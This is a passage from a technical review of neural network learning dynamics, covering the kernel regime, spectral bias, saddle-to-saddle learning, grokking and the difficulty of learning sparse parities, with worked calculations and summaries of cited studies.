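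They tested the method on linear regression with ten inputs, stopped after 500 steps. The full penalty has 55 unknown numbers, and a single trained model provides only ten equations. Combining ten models trained on different datasets recovered the penalty the theory predicts. They could fit only a simplified penalty from one model. This penalty differed from the theoretical one, yet training with it to convergence produced the same weights as early stopping. Matching the weights of one model therefore doesn't show that an estimated penalty is the right one.

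The method can also provide evidence against a proposed explanation. In linear models, dropout, which switches off random units during training, acts like a penalty on squared weights. When Rudoler and colleagues fitted the simplest such penalty to MNIST classifiers trained with dropout, it explained only a small part of the remaining gradient. Networks retrained with that penalty instead of dropout did not match the original test performance. A single penalty strength is evidently too simple to describe dropout in deep networks.

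### The function at the end of training

Every step of gradient descent changes the weights by a combination of the gradients at the training examples. A weight change perpendicular to all of these gradients would leave the training outputs as they were and only add to the distance from $\theta_0$. Training the linear model to convergence therefore selects, from all the weights that fit the data, those closest to the starting weights. If $\Theta_{XX}$ is the matrix of kernel values between training examples, the final function is

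$$f_\infty(x)=f_{\theta_0}(x)+\sum_{i,j}\Theta(x,x_i)\,\big[\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\big]_{ij}\,\big(y_j-f_{\theta_0}(x_j)\big).$$

This is also the interpolating function closest to $f_{\theta_0}$ in the kernel's norm. To calculate the norm, write the change in the function as $g=\sum_k a_k\phi_k$, where the eigenfunctions $\phi_k$ extend the eigenvectors to all possible inputs. Then

$$\|g\|_\Theta^2=\sum_k\frac{a_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

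In the kernel regime, a simple change is one with a small kernel norm. A pattern with eigenvalue 0.01 adds 100 times as much to the squared norm as an equally large pattern with eigenvalue 1. The eigenvalues thus determine both the order in which the network learns patterns and which of the functions that fit the data it ends up learning.

The random starting function $f_{\theta_0}$ still affects predictions away from the training examples. Lee and colleagues showed that, in the infinite-width limit, if only the last layer trains, the trained networks are distributed like random networks that fit the data. The crude learner that redraws its weights until they fit also produces this distribution. They showed that this generally does not hold if every layer trains.

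### Why smooth functions usually come first

With plenty of data, applying the kernel to a function averages the function's values with weights $\Theta(x,x')$. Similar inputs usually have similar gradients, so nearby inputs get the most weight. Averaging over a small neighbourhood hardly changes a slowly varying function, but it cancels the peaks and troughs of a rapidly oscillating one. Slowly varying functions therefore tend to have large eigenvalues.

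Basri and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues for a two-layer ReLU network whose inputs lie on a circle and whose first layer alone is trainable. For two inputs separated by an angle $\delta$ between 0 and $\pi$, the kernel is

$$\Theta=\frac{1}{4\pi}(1+\cos\delta)(\pi-\delta).$$

If the data are spread evenly, the eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves. For odd frequencies $q$ of 3 or more, the eigenvalue is proportional to $1/q^2$, so frequency 15 takes 25 times as long to learn as frequency 3. On a sphere in $d$ dimensions, learning time grows roughly as $q^d$ at high frequencies, so in ten dimensions, doubling the frequency multiplies the time by about a thousand. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proved that the network learns each eigenfunction at a separate rate.

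How fast the eigenvalues fall depends on the shape of the features. The network with fixed thresholds trains its output weights, so its features are ReLU ramps and its eigenvalues fall as $1/q^4$. Training the first layer gives features with steps, which make rapidly varying functions easier to build. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) similarly notes that the kinks in ReLU weaken the bias towards low frequencies.

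### The first frequency experiments

Two groups reported in mid-2018 that networks learn low frequencies first. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, ..., 50. The network learned the lower frequencies first, even when the higher ones had up to ten times the amplitude. The group called this tendency spectral bias.

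They also added noise to the labels of MNIST digits, in the form of low- or high-frequency waves. Low-frequency noise harmed the network's performance on held-out digits, but high-frequency noise hardly affected its best score, because the network reached that score by fitting the true labels before it began to fit the noise. Early stopping can therefore filter out high-frequency noise in an ordinary network too.

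The other group reported the same order on images in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018). Frequency here describes the function from images to labels, not the detail within an image. Xu, Zhang and colleagues extended the work to larger networks in *Frequency Principle* (2019). They split the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 into a smooth part and a remainder by averaging each label with those of similar images. The error on the smooth part fell faster in every network they tried, including the 16-layer VGG16.

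Networks learn low frequencies first, but the Jacobi method, a classical step-by-step way of solving equations from physics, removes high-frequency errors first. Xu and colleagues solved one such equation faster by starting with a network and finishing with the Jacobi method. They also used networks' bias towards low frequencies, called spectral bias, to explain why networks generalise badly on the parity function, which consists mostly of high frequencies. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) describes spectral bias as helpful on some tasks but a hindrance in science and engineering problems that need fine detail.

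### Smoothness relative to the data

Fixed Fourier frequencies proved too crude a measure of what networks learn easily. Rahaman and colleagues had already found an exception with inputs on a flower-shaped curve. When the curve had more petals, the network learned rapid variation along it more easily, because a function that varied slowly across the plane could vary rapidly along the curve. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found a related effect in image classifiers. Changes that improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the images of each class.

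Networks usually learn low frequencies first, but the data can reverse this order. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) describes a network whose input features are made from random waves. When the frequencies of these waves centre on a chosen value instead of zero, the network learns frequencies near that value before the low ones.

*The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay, 2026) shows how quickly models learn each frequency when trained to solve Poisson's equation. In a linear model, the error at frequency $k$ shrinks as $e^{-\sigma_k^2t}$, where $t$ is training time and $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the training inputs at that frequency. If the variance falls as $1/k^4$, frequency 10 takes 10,000 times as long to learn as frequency 1. If all frequencies have equal variance, the model learns them at the same rate, even though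 the correct solutions are still smooth.

They also point out that relative error can give a false impression of spectral bias. In their fully connected non-linear networks, the final error was about the same size at most frequencies, but the correct solution had much smaller high-frequency components, so the relative error was larger there. Xu and colleagues measured relative error on images dominated by low frequencies, so this could explain part of their result. The sine-wave experiment avoids the problem because its high frequencies were at least as strong as its low ones.

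A more general formula comes from Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*. It applies to kernels that treat all directions alike, including the tangent kernels of fully connected networks. Let $\gamma_i$ be the variance of the data along its $i$th principal direction. A polynomial pattern with degree $\alpha_i$ in each direction then has an eigenvalue of about

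$$\lambda_\alpha\approx c_{|\alpha|}\prod_i\gamma_i^{\alpha_i},$$

where $c_{|\alpha|}$ depends on the kernel and the total degree. Suppose two directions have variances 0.5 and 0.01, and $c_1=c_2=1$. A quadratic pattern along the first has eigenvalue 0.25, while a linear pattern along the second has eigenvalue 0.01. The kernel learns the curved pattern 25 times as fast because the data vary so much more in that direction.

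Karkada and colleagues proved the formula for Gaussian data in two limiting cases. The formula also predicted test error at different training-set sizes on real image datasets, including ImageNet. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) still relies on a related conjecture. Architecture also affects which patterns a network favours. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found evidence that convolutional image generators favour wave-like patterns adapted to the image, but found no such patterns in a transformer-based generator.

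### Limits of the kernel account

The linear approximation requires a very wide network or large starting weights. Large weights help because a small relative change in them can shift the output enough to fit the data. Lee and colleagues found good agreement with the linear model in some practical architectures, but Basri and colleagues cite several studies in which kernel models performed somewhat worse than ordinary networks.

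In *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that for squared loss and continuous training, $\dot e=-Me$ is exact for any network if $M$ is the current kernel. The kernel regime adds the assumption that the features, and therefore $M$, stay fixed. They argue that when $M$ changes, training noise pushes it to give large eigenvalues to functions that are smooth relative to the data. Their derivation assumes equally strong noise in all directions, and the effect disappears without noise.

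Fixed features are especially limiting when the target depends on only a few hidden directions. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions and the target is a purely cubic function of one unknown direction. There are 171,600 independent cubic patterns on this sphere, and they all have the same eigenvalue because the kernel treats all directions alike. Training on $n$ examples changes the function by a combination of only $n$ kernel functions. With 10,000 examples, this change can capture at most about 6% of the target's variance, averaged over the possible hidden directions. A network that can change its features could instead find the direction, which takes only 100 numbers to describe.

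Networks may still learn patterns in the order the kernel formula predicts when their features change. Karkada and colleagues observed this order in fully connected networks with changing features, trained on polynomial patterns in CIFAR-5m, a large collection of small images.

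## Learning in stages from small starting weights

In the kernel regime, a network starts improving on every pattern at once, though at different speeds. When training starts from very small weights, however, the loss often barely moves for a long time, drops quickly, and then stalls again. During each drop, the network adds another component to the function it computes. Even a network without non-linearities behaves this way, and its training is simple enough to solve by hand.

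### One direction of a linear network

A two-layer linear network computes $f(x)=W_2W_1x$. A single layer could represent the same functions, but with two layers the weights multiply each other, which makes their training non-linear. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved this training process for uncorrelated inputs with equal variance. The target then splits into separate singular directions, each linking an input pattern to an output pattern with strength $s$.

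For one such direction, let $w$ be the weight from the input pattern to the hidden layer and $v$ the weight from the hidden layer to the output pattern. The network's own strength in this direction is $a=vw$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(s-vw)^2$. With very small steps, gradient descent gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=v(s-a),\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=w(s-a),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=(v^2+w^2)(s-a).$$

If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal. Then $v^2+w^2=2a$, and

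$$\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a),\qquad t_{1/2}=\frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{s-a_0}{a_0},$$

where $a_0$ is the starting strength and $t_{1/2}$ is the time at which $a$ reaches half of $s$. While $a$ is tiny its growth is tiny too, so the direction seems dormant at first. The table shows when two directions, with $s=4$ and $s=1$, reach 10%, 50% and 90% of their final strength.

| Starting strength | Direction | 10% | 50% | 90% |
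|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $s=4$ | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 |
| 0.001 | $s=1$ | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |
| 0.1 | $s=4$ | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | $s=1$ | 0 | 1.10 | 2.20 |

A direction takes about $2.2/s$ to climb from 10% to 90% of its final strength. The starting strength $a_0$ affects only the wait before this climb. With $a_0 = 0.001$, the weak direction has reached 1.4% of its final strength when the strong one reaches 90%, so the total loss falls from 8.5 to about 0.5 and stays near there for a while. With $a_0 = 0.1$, the weak direction is at 32% by that point, and the two stages merge.

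During the pause, the network is close to a saddle point. If $v$ and $w$ are both zero in the weak direction, the gradient there is zero, but raising both together would lower the loss. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) has a theorem for the limit where the starting weights go to zero. If the starting strength is of order $\rho$, a direction of strength $s$ switches on at about $t=\ln(1/\rho)/(2s)$. The waits grow in proportion to $\ln(1/\rho)$, while the jumps between them take roughly constant time.

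The network learns in stages because it has two layers. A single layer trained on the same data would follow $da/dt=s-a$, so both directions would reach half strength at $t=0.69$.

The exact solution assumes that the directions do not interfere with each other in the hidden layer. Linear networks still followed the predicted curves closely in simulations that started from small random weights, where the directions do interfere. So did a tanh network on the same task, though Saxe and colleagues warned that this probably depends on the problem. The theory is more complete for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) credits Pesme and Flammarion with a 2023 procedure that gives every saddle and every jump time.

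### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Zhang and colleagues, who measure simplicity by the number of effective units (neurons, kernels or attention heads), extend this account to other architectures.

Their argument starts with a narrow network that has stopped improving. Its gradient is zero, but its loss may still be high because it has too few units. We can add a unit without changing the function by giving the new unit zero weights, or by copying an existing unit and splitting its output weight between the two, so that an output weight of 2 becomes 0.5 and 1.5. Every gradient in the wider network is then equal or proportional to a gradient in the narrow one, so it is also zero. The wider network is stuck at the same function, but it usually has a direction that lowers the loss, which the narrow network lacked, and this makes the point a saddle. Fukumizu and Amari described both constructions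 for fully connected networks in 2000. Zhang and colleagues added versions in which the new unit is a multiple or a combination of existing ones.

A wide network can behave like a narrow one for a long time because certain relationships between its units' weights persist during training. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they remain identical. Similarly, a ReLU unit whose weights are a positive multiple of another's remains a multiple of it. The weight settings that satisfy such a relationship form an invariant manifold, a set that training never leaves once it is inside. Each relationship reduces the effective number of units by one, so a network of 100 ReLU units that are all positive multiples of one another can compute only what a single unit could.

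Random starting weights are never exactly on such a manifold, but they can be close to one. Near a saddle, small deviations grow. If the fastest-growing deviation breaks only one relationship, the network leaves the saddle along a manifold with one more effective unit and follows it to the next saddle. This repeats until the network has enough effective units to fit the data. A function is simple in this sense if it needs few effective units, so which functions are simple depends on the architecture.

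| Architecture | A simple function has | Weights at a saddle with one effective unit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear network | low rank | all units lie along one direction |
| ReLU network | few kinks | all units are positive multiples of one |
| Convolutional network | few kernels | all kernels are multiples of one |
| Linear self-attention | few heads | one head is large and the rest are near zero |

Zhang and colleagues proved the results on added units and invariant manifolds for networks of any depth and for any training data. Their account of the movement between saddles is less secure. They analysed it only for two-layer networks whose units are linear or quadratic in their weights. They derived the early growth away from a saddle mathematically and used a heuristic argument to extend this to the full cycle. They showed the stages in simulations for ReLU networks and offered a conjecture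 for deep networks.

Based on the theory, Zhang and colleagues expect that tanh networks are an exception and generally don't learn from saddle to saddle. A tanh unit is almost linear near zero, so when a tanh network starts with small weights, they first line up along one direction, as in a linear network. But units whose weights are multiples of each other don't stay that way as the weights grow, so no manifold leads the network to a saddle with one effective unit.

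A function with few effective units may still be hard for a narrow network to find. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) studied the parity of $k$ unknown inputs out of $D$ in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*. Once the relevant inputs are known, the number of units needed grows with $k$ but not with $D$. But to detect those inputs from gradients with a fixed amount of noise, a broad class of learners needs a starting representation whose effective width grows roughly as $D^{k-1}$. For $k=3$, doubling $D$ roughly quadruples that width.

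### Differences between directions and between units

In a linear network, the stages come from differences in strength between directions in the data. While the weights are near zero, all the units grow together, and their weights along a direction of strength $s$ grow as $e^{st}$. Suppose the weights start at a scale of $\varepsilon=0.001$ and two directions have strengths 4 and 1. When the weights along the strong direction reach a size of about 1, those along the weak direction are still only about $\varepsilon^{1-1/4}=0.006$.

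If the units are quadratic in their weights, as in linear self-attention, the stages come mainly from random differences in the units' starting sizes. The basic growth law is $dz/dt=z^2$, where $z$ is the size of a unit, and its solution is $z(t)=1/(1/z_0-t)$. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, a difference of about 10%, the larger one reaches 1 at $t=99$, when the smaller one is only at 0.08. With exponential growth, the relative difference would have stayed at about 10%.

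Zhang and colleagues tested the distinction by changing the data and the width separately, on targets with three directions. When they made the directions equally strong, a linear network learned all three at once after the initial plateau, while the plateaus in linear self-attention shortened but did not disappear. Adding attention heads also shortened these plateaus, because the largest starting values lie closer together when there are more random draws. Adding units to the linear network had little effect.

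Networks can learn in stages without small starting weights. Zhang and colleagues also started linear networks from large weights of low rank, close to an invariant manifold but far from any saddle. The loss fell immediately and only later showed plateaus. If the starting rank was already sufficient for the task, the loss fell quickly with no plateau, even though the final weights had low rank. A smooth loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a network is in the kernel regime. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (2026) proves that two-layer networks with ordinary random starting weights learn the lower-order parts of certain targets before the higher-order parts. How hard each new part is to find depends on its leap complexity, which the next section covers. Changing the optimiser to Muon can remove the stages.

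### ReLU networks

For ReLU networks, a full proof of learning in stages exists in one special case. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks whose training inputs are all at right angles to each other, in the limit of vanishing starting weights. At each jump, one neuron grows from almost nothing and fits all the remaining examples to which it responds, while the other neurons do not change.

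A short calculation gives the order in which neurons jump for a training set of 64 examples, all of length 1 and with label 1. Time is in units of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the starting scale. A neuron with a positive output weight that responds to $k$ unfitted examples grows at a rate of $\sqrt{k}/64$ on a logarithmic scale, and it jumps when its total growth reaches 1. Neuron A responds to 20 examples and jumps at $64/\sqrt{20}=14.3$. Neuron B responds to 12 and would jump at 18.5 if it were alone. If A fits six of those 12 when it jumps, B then grows more slowly and jumps at 20.2.

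Town and colleagues turned this into an algorithm that predicts every jump without training the network. In a test with six neurons and 64 examples, the loss dropped at the predicted times. The final sum of squared weights is within a constant factor of the smallest possible for a network that fits the data, so in this setting learning in stages leads to a function that is simple by the norm measure too.

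Deep ReLU networks are much harder to analyse. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies how they leave the saddle at zero. While the weights are tiny, their direction changes much faster than their size, so they settle into an escape direction and then grow along it. In a two-layer network this growth is exponential, so shrinking the starting weights tenfold adds only a fixed amount to the escape time. With $L>2$ layers, the escape time is proportional to $\|\theta_0\|^{-(L-2)}$, so the same change makes it 100 times longer in a four-layer network.

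Bantzis and colleagues proved that the fastest escape direction is close to rank one in the deeper layers. In layer $\ell$, the share of the squared singular values outside the largest is at most

$$\frac{8c}{\sqrt{\ell}-c},$$

where $c$ depends on the data and the escape speed. This bound is loose at ordinary depths. If $c=1$, it falls below 100% only after layer 81. The early layers can have a higher rank, and Bantzis and colleagues give an example in which the first layer has rank two and all the later ones have rank one.

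The theorem covers only the fastest way out of the first saddle, and training may take a slower one. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that bottleneck rank, the smallest number of dimensions through which the function's computation can pass, increases steadily over later saddles. A function of 100 inputs that first reduces them to two numbers has a bottleneck rank of at most 2, however complicated the remaining steps are.

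### The starting scale as a switch

The two-weight model also shows how larger starting weights lead to the kernel regime. The gradient of $a=vw$ has entries $v$ and $w$, so the tangent kernel is $v^2+w^2$. Suppose training starts at $v=10$ and $w=0$ with a target of $s=4$. Training leaves $v^2-w^2$ unchanged, so the kernel starts at 100 and ends at about 100.3. Since the kernel hardly changes, the error shrinks as $e^{-100t}$, and the model would learn a direction with $s=1$ at the same speed. If both weights instead start at $\sqrt{0.001}$, the kernel grows from 0.002 to 8, a factor of 4,000.

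A network with small starting weights therefore has to build its features as it learns. Bantzis and colleagues place a third regime, called mean-field, at the transition, where the features change but training does not stall at a series of saddles.

Multiplying the network's output by a large constant $\alpha$ has a similar effect to increasing the starting weights, provided one first subtracts the starting output. The weights then need to move only about $1/\alpha$ as far to produce a given change in the output, so the features stay nearly fixed. Researchers can therefore use $\alpha$ to adjust the amount of feature learning without changing the starting weights.

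### Grokking as a change of regime

A network can apparently begin in the kernel regime and leave it later. Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small networks trained on arithmetic tasks can fit their training examples almost perfectly while still answering new ones poorly, and that test accuracy then rises sharply thousands of steps later. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

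In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) proposed that such a network first fits the data with its starting features and learns better ones afterwards. ("Lazy" is another name for the kernel regime, and "rich" for feature learning.) Their main example is a two-layer network whose target is the square of the input's component along one hidden direction in $D$ dimensions. The starting kernel strongly favours linear functions and needs on the order of $D^2$ examples to learn a quadratic one, while a network that learns features needs only about $D$. For $D=100$, grokking should therefore occur between roughly 100 and 10,000 examples, where the kernel solution fits the training data but generalises badly.

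In the experiment, the network first added a linear component that the target doesn't have, and test loss rose. After 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, the weights began to line up with the hidden direction and test loss fell. A larger $\alpha$ lengthened this delay, and a small enough $\alpha$ removed it.

Kumar and colleagues also varied the target while keeping $\alpha$ fixed. They used eigenvectors of the starting kernel as labels to control how well the starting features suited the task. With the top eigenvector, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th, the network grokked, and with the 100th it never generalised from the available data.

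These networks were trained with plain gradient descent without weight decay, and their weight norm rose. This is evidence against earlier theories that grokking depends on weight decay shrinking the weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also describes the causal link between weight norm and grokking as unclear.

Weight decay can still cause the change of regime. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses a fast phase that reaches the kernel solution, followed by a slow drift towards the feature-learning one. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, explain what could drive such a drift. With weight decay of strength $\beta$ (scaled to match the loss), a two-layer ReLU network with squared loss and a fixed kernel never fits its targets exactly. In a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, it leaves a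 fraction

$$\frac{2\beta}{\lambda_k+2\beta}$$

of the target unlearned. For $\beta=0.001$, this is 0.2% if the eigenvalue is 1 and 17% if it is 0.01. The classifications may all be right by then, but the remaining errors keep changing the kernel, and they are largest in the patterns that the current features represent worst. Pracher and colleagues then assume that correcting a pattern also strengthens the features that represent it. The task's patterns grow until the network can generalise, after a delay proportional to one over the product of learning rate and weight decay.

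In a network trained on addition modulo 97, the periodic structure suited to this task kept strengthening in the kernel between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy had levelled off for much of that time. A grid of 7,560 networks trained on addition modulo 23 showed the predicted delays. Pracher and colleagues point out that linear models with fixed features can grok with the same dependence on learning rate and weight decay, so the measured change in the kernel is better evidence of feature learning than the delays, which prove little on their own.

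### How sharp the change is

*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) found that during grokking on modular addition, permutations and parity, a network's features improve before test accuracy starts to rise. The team projected the network's internal representations onto fewer and fewer random dimensions and recorded the smallest number at which the classes were still likely to be linearly separable. A lower number means better features. Depending on the task and architecture, about 5% to 50% of the total improvement on test inputs came before test accuracy began to rise. The output layer adapted to the training examples faster than the features improved. These results fit a gradual shift between regimes better than an abrupt one. Whether grokking is a phase transition in the physicist's sense remains disputed, according to *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*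 (2026).

Chou and colleagues also re-examined an experiment on handwritten digits that Kumar and colleagues had used as support. The experiment produces grokking only if the starting weights are multiplied by more than four and the network is trained on 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. The network's features were getting worse before test accuracy rose, and the delay in test accuracy vanished under standard training. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how features normally develop.

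The case for a change of regime is also weaker in transformers. Kumar and colleagues made grokking disappear in a one-layer transformer by lowering $\alpha$. When they varied $\alpha$, they divided the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ to keep the early speed of training constant. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, point out that this correction suits squared loss and plain gradient descent. Transformers usually train with AdamW, which already largely cancels the effect of $\alpha$ because it rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. At $\alpha=0.15$, the correction would multiply the learning rate by about 44, and common versions of AdamW would also apply weight decay 44 times as strongly. Either change alone speeds up generalisation.

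When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, the trend reversed, and networks with a larger $\alpha$ generalised sooner. The features in their transformers changed throughout training, including at the start. Normalising the inputs to the transformer's fully connected layers shortened the delay more than normalising at any other point they compared, apparently because it stopped those layers from using the size of their inputs to memorise examples.

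## Which functions and features are easy or hard to learn

The time between two stages of learning depends on the target function and can be short or extremely long. Two targets may use the same few inputs and have similarly short descriptions, yet one can take a network a hundred times as many steps to learn as the other. Researchers have studied this mostly with parity functions, for which they can calculate how weak the training signal is.

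### Why parity is hard for gradient descent

If each input is +1 or −1, parity is the product of the inputs, so $x_1x_2x_3$ is −1 when an odd number of the three are −1. In the sparse parity problem, the label is the product of $k$ inputs out of $d$, and the learner must find which ones. With $d=100$ and $k=3$ there are 161,700 triples. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 25 examples nearly always leave only the right triple. If the labels contain no noise, Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, finds it efficiently. However, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a learner that can only query noisy averages over the data needs on the order of $d^k$ queries, or a million here.

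Gradient descent also relies on averages over examples, and on random inputs no single input or pair of inputs correlates with $x_1x_2x_3$. If a hidden unit's weights start at about $1/\sqrt d=0.1$, the average gradient for $w_3$ is roughly proportional to $w_1w_2=0.01$, while a single example gives a gradient of about 1 with an almost random sign. Averaging over $n$ examples reduces this noise to about $1/\sqrt n$, so the average gradient can be distinguished from the noise only after about 10,000 examples.

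The target $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ contains the same product but is much easier to learn. Since $x_1$ correlates with the output, $w_1$ grows quickly. Once $w_1$ is near 1, the term $x_1x_2$ gives $w_2$ a gradient of about 1, compared with 0.1 at the start. Once $w_2$ has also grown, the gradient for $w_3$ is about 1 too, so the network can learn the variables one at a time.

### Leap complexity

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turned this difference into a general measure. Write the target as a sum of products, and let $S_1,\dots,S_m$ be the sets of variables in those products. Put the products in some order and count how many new variables each one adds. The leap complexity is the largest of these counts, for the order that keeps it smallest:

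$$\text{Leap}=\min_{\text{orders}}\;\max_i\;\big|S_i\setminus(S_1\cup\dots\cup S_{i-1})\big|.$$

For example, $x_1+x_1x_2x_3+x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6x_7$ has leap 4, because the last product adds $x_4$ to $x_7$ all at once.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD with a new example at every step needs about $d^{\max(\text{leap}-1,\,1)}$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each step computes a gradient with $d$ entries per unit, so the total computation is about $d^{\max(\text{leap},\,2)}$. The table gives both for $d=100$.

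| Target | Leap | Steps | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ | 1 | $10^2$ | $10^4$ |
| $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ | 2 | $10^2$ | $10^4$ |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | $10^4$ | $10^6$ |

A kernel method cannot use the easier terms to help it learn the harder ones. The number of examples it needs depends on how many variables are in the target's largest product, so it needs on the order of $d^3$ examples for each of the three targets.

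In one experiment, a network with 300 hidden units learned a sum of four products, which contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 of the 100 inputs. The test error fell in stages, in the saddle-to-saddle pattern. The network took roughly $d$ steps to learn the first product, $d^3$ for each of the next two, which have a leap of 4, and $d^4$ for the last, which has a leap of 5.

The conjecture covers fully connected networks on random binary or Gaussian inputs, for targets that depend on a small, fixed number of variables. It excludes a negligible set of targets with specially tuned coefficients, because earlier work had found leap-1 functions of this kind that networks do not learn in about $d$ steps. The proof is much narrower, covering only two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and nested products, each containing the one before. It also requires a modified training procedure that trains one layer after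 the other and restricts the size of the first layer's weights after each step. The figure of $10^4$ steps for $x_1x_2x_3$ with binary inputs is therefore still a conjecture, but earlier work established that two-layer networks learn staircases like the first target in about $d$ steps.

Lower bounds for SGD itself are harder to prove, and most existing ones apply instead to an idealised learner that receives averages with artificial noise. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, proved one for unmodified SGD on Gaussian inputs, with a loss that rewards correlation with the label. If the target is a product of $p$ smooth, bounded, mean-zero functions, each depending on a different hidden direction, SGD needs at least about $d^{p-1}$ steps, in line with the conjecture. The gradient is so weak compared with its noise that the weights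 move almost like a random walk, and their alignment with the hidden directions stays near $1/\sqrt d$. For deep networks, the theorem also requires that rare, very large gradients do not dominate training.

Barzilai and Shamir also warn against overinterpreting the older bounds. Other researchers had designed a highly artificial network that learns parities with SGD, which seems impossible under the noisy-average argument. The difficulty seems to come more from ordinary architectures and starting weights than from gradient descent itself.

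### Why fewer examples can be faster

These results assume that the learner never sees an example twice, and they can change considerably when examples are repeated. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on the parity of 6 inputs out of 20, using the whole dataset at every step. With $2^{14}$ examples, training converged in 1,500 steps. With all $2^{20}$ possible inputs, it took more than 2,000 steps, each requiring 64 times as much computation. The smaller dataset reduced the total computation by a factor of about 100.

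Liu and colleagues attribute the speed-up to chance imbalances in a small sample, which make the output weights grow sooner. Larger output weights then increase the gradient for the first layer, which has to find the relevant inputs. Noise between batches can't explain the speed-up, because training didn't use batches. In support of their explanation, a small dataset with random labels gave a comparable speed-up, even though it contained no information about the task. Changing individual layers' initial weight sizes or learning rates also removed much of the small datasets' advantage. So small datasets help at least partly by compensating for default settings that suit parity badly.

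*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared a three-layer fully connected network with a small transformer on a harder version of the problem, in which a randomly chosen half of the $d$ input bits determined the label. In the main experiments, both models trained for up to 10,000 steps with 256 examples per step. The fully connected network reliably learned parities up to $d=16$ from 8,000 examples and up to $d=22$ from 80,000.

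The transformer behaved quite differently. The table shows the largest even $d$ at which it reached 99% test accuracy, first with a fixed number of steps and then with a number proportional to the training set size.

| Training examples | Largest $d$, 10,000 steps | Steps when scaled | Largest $d$, scaled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 14 | 3,000 | 14 |
| 8,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 16 |
| 24,000 | 16 | 30,000 | 16 |
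| 80,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 18 |
| 240,000 | not tested | 300,000 | 20 |
| New examples at every step | 8 | not tested | not tested |

With a fixed number of steps, the transformer failed in two ways. At $d=18$ with 2,400 examples, it memorised the training set, fitting 99.3% of it but getting only 53.7% of the test set right. With 80,000 examples, it ran out of steps before it found the relevant bits or memorised much, and its training accuracy was 50.6%, no better than guessing. Using a tenth of the data for most of training and then switching to the full set worked better than using the full set throughout.

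When the number of steps grew with the dataset, more data helped again. Paren argues that larger datasets still slow the transformer down. At $d=22$, its training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples and 77.1% with 240,000, despite ten times as many steps. But training accuracy also counts memorised examples, and a smaller set is easier to memorise. Test accuracy was higher with the larger set, at 70.2% against 59.7%. The results with a fixed number of steps are therefore better evidence of a slowdown.

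The leap formula does not predict these limits. For $d=16$ with eight relevant bits, it gives $16^7$, or about 270 million single-example steps, but both models succeeded after processing at most 2.56 million examples. The formula describes how the number of steps grows with $d$ when the leap stays fixed, and here the leap grows with $d$. Paren also used the Adam optimiser and repeated the examples. The success at $d=16$ is still strong evidence about the models' inductive biases, because they saw only about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs and learned the parity function even though many other functions fit the same examples.

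### Sensitivity in transformers

Transformers have particular difficulty with functions whose output changes when one input bit flips. Attention combines information from different positions by taking weighted averages. If attention spreads over all $N$ input bits, flipping one bit changes such an average by only about $1/N$. To compute parity, the network has to reverse its output in response to this tiny change.

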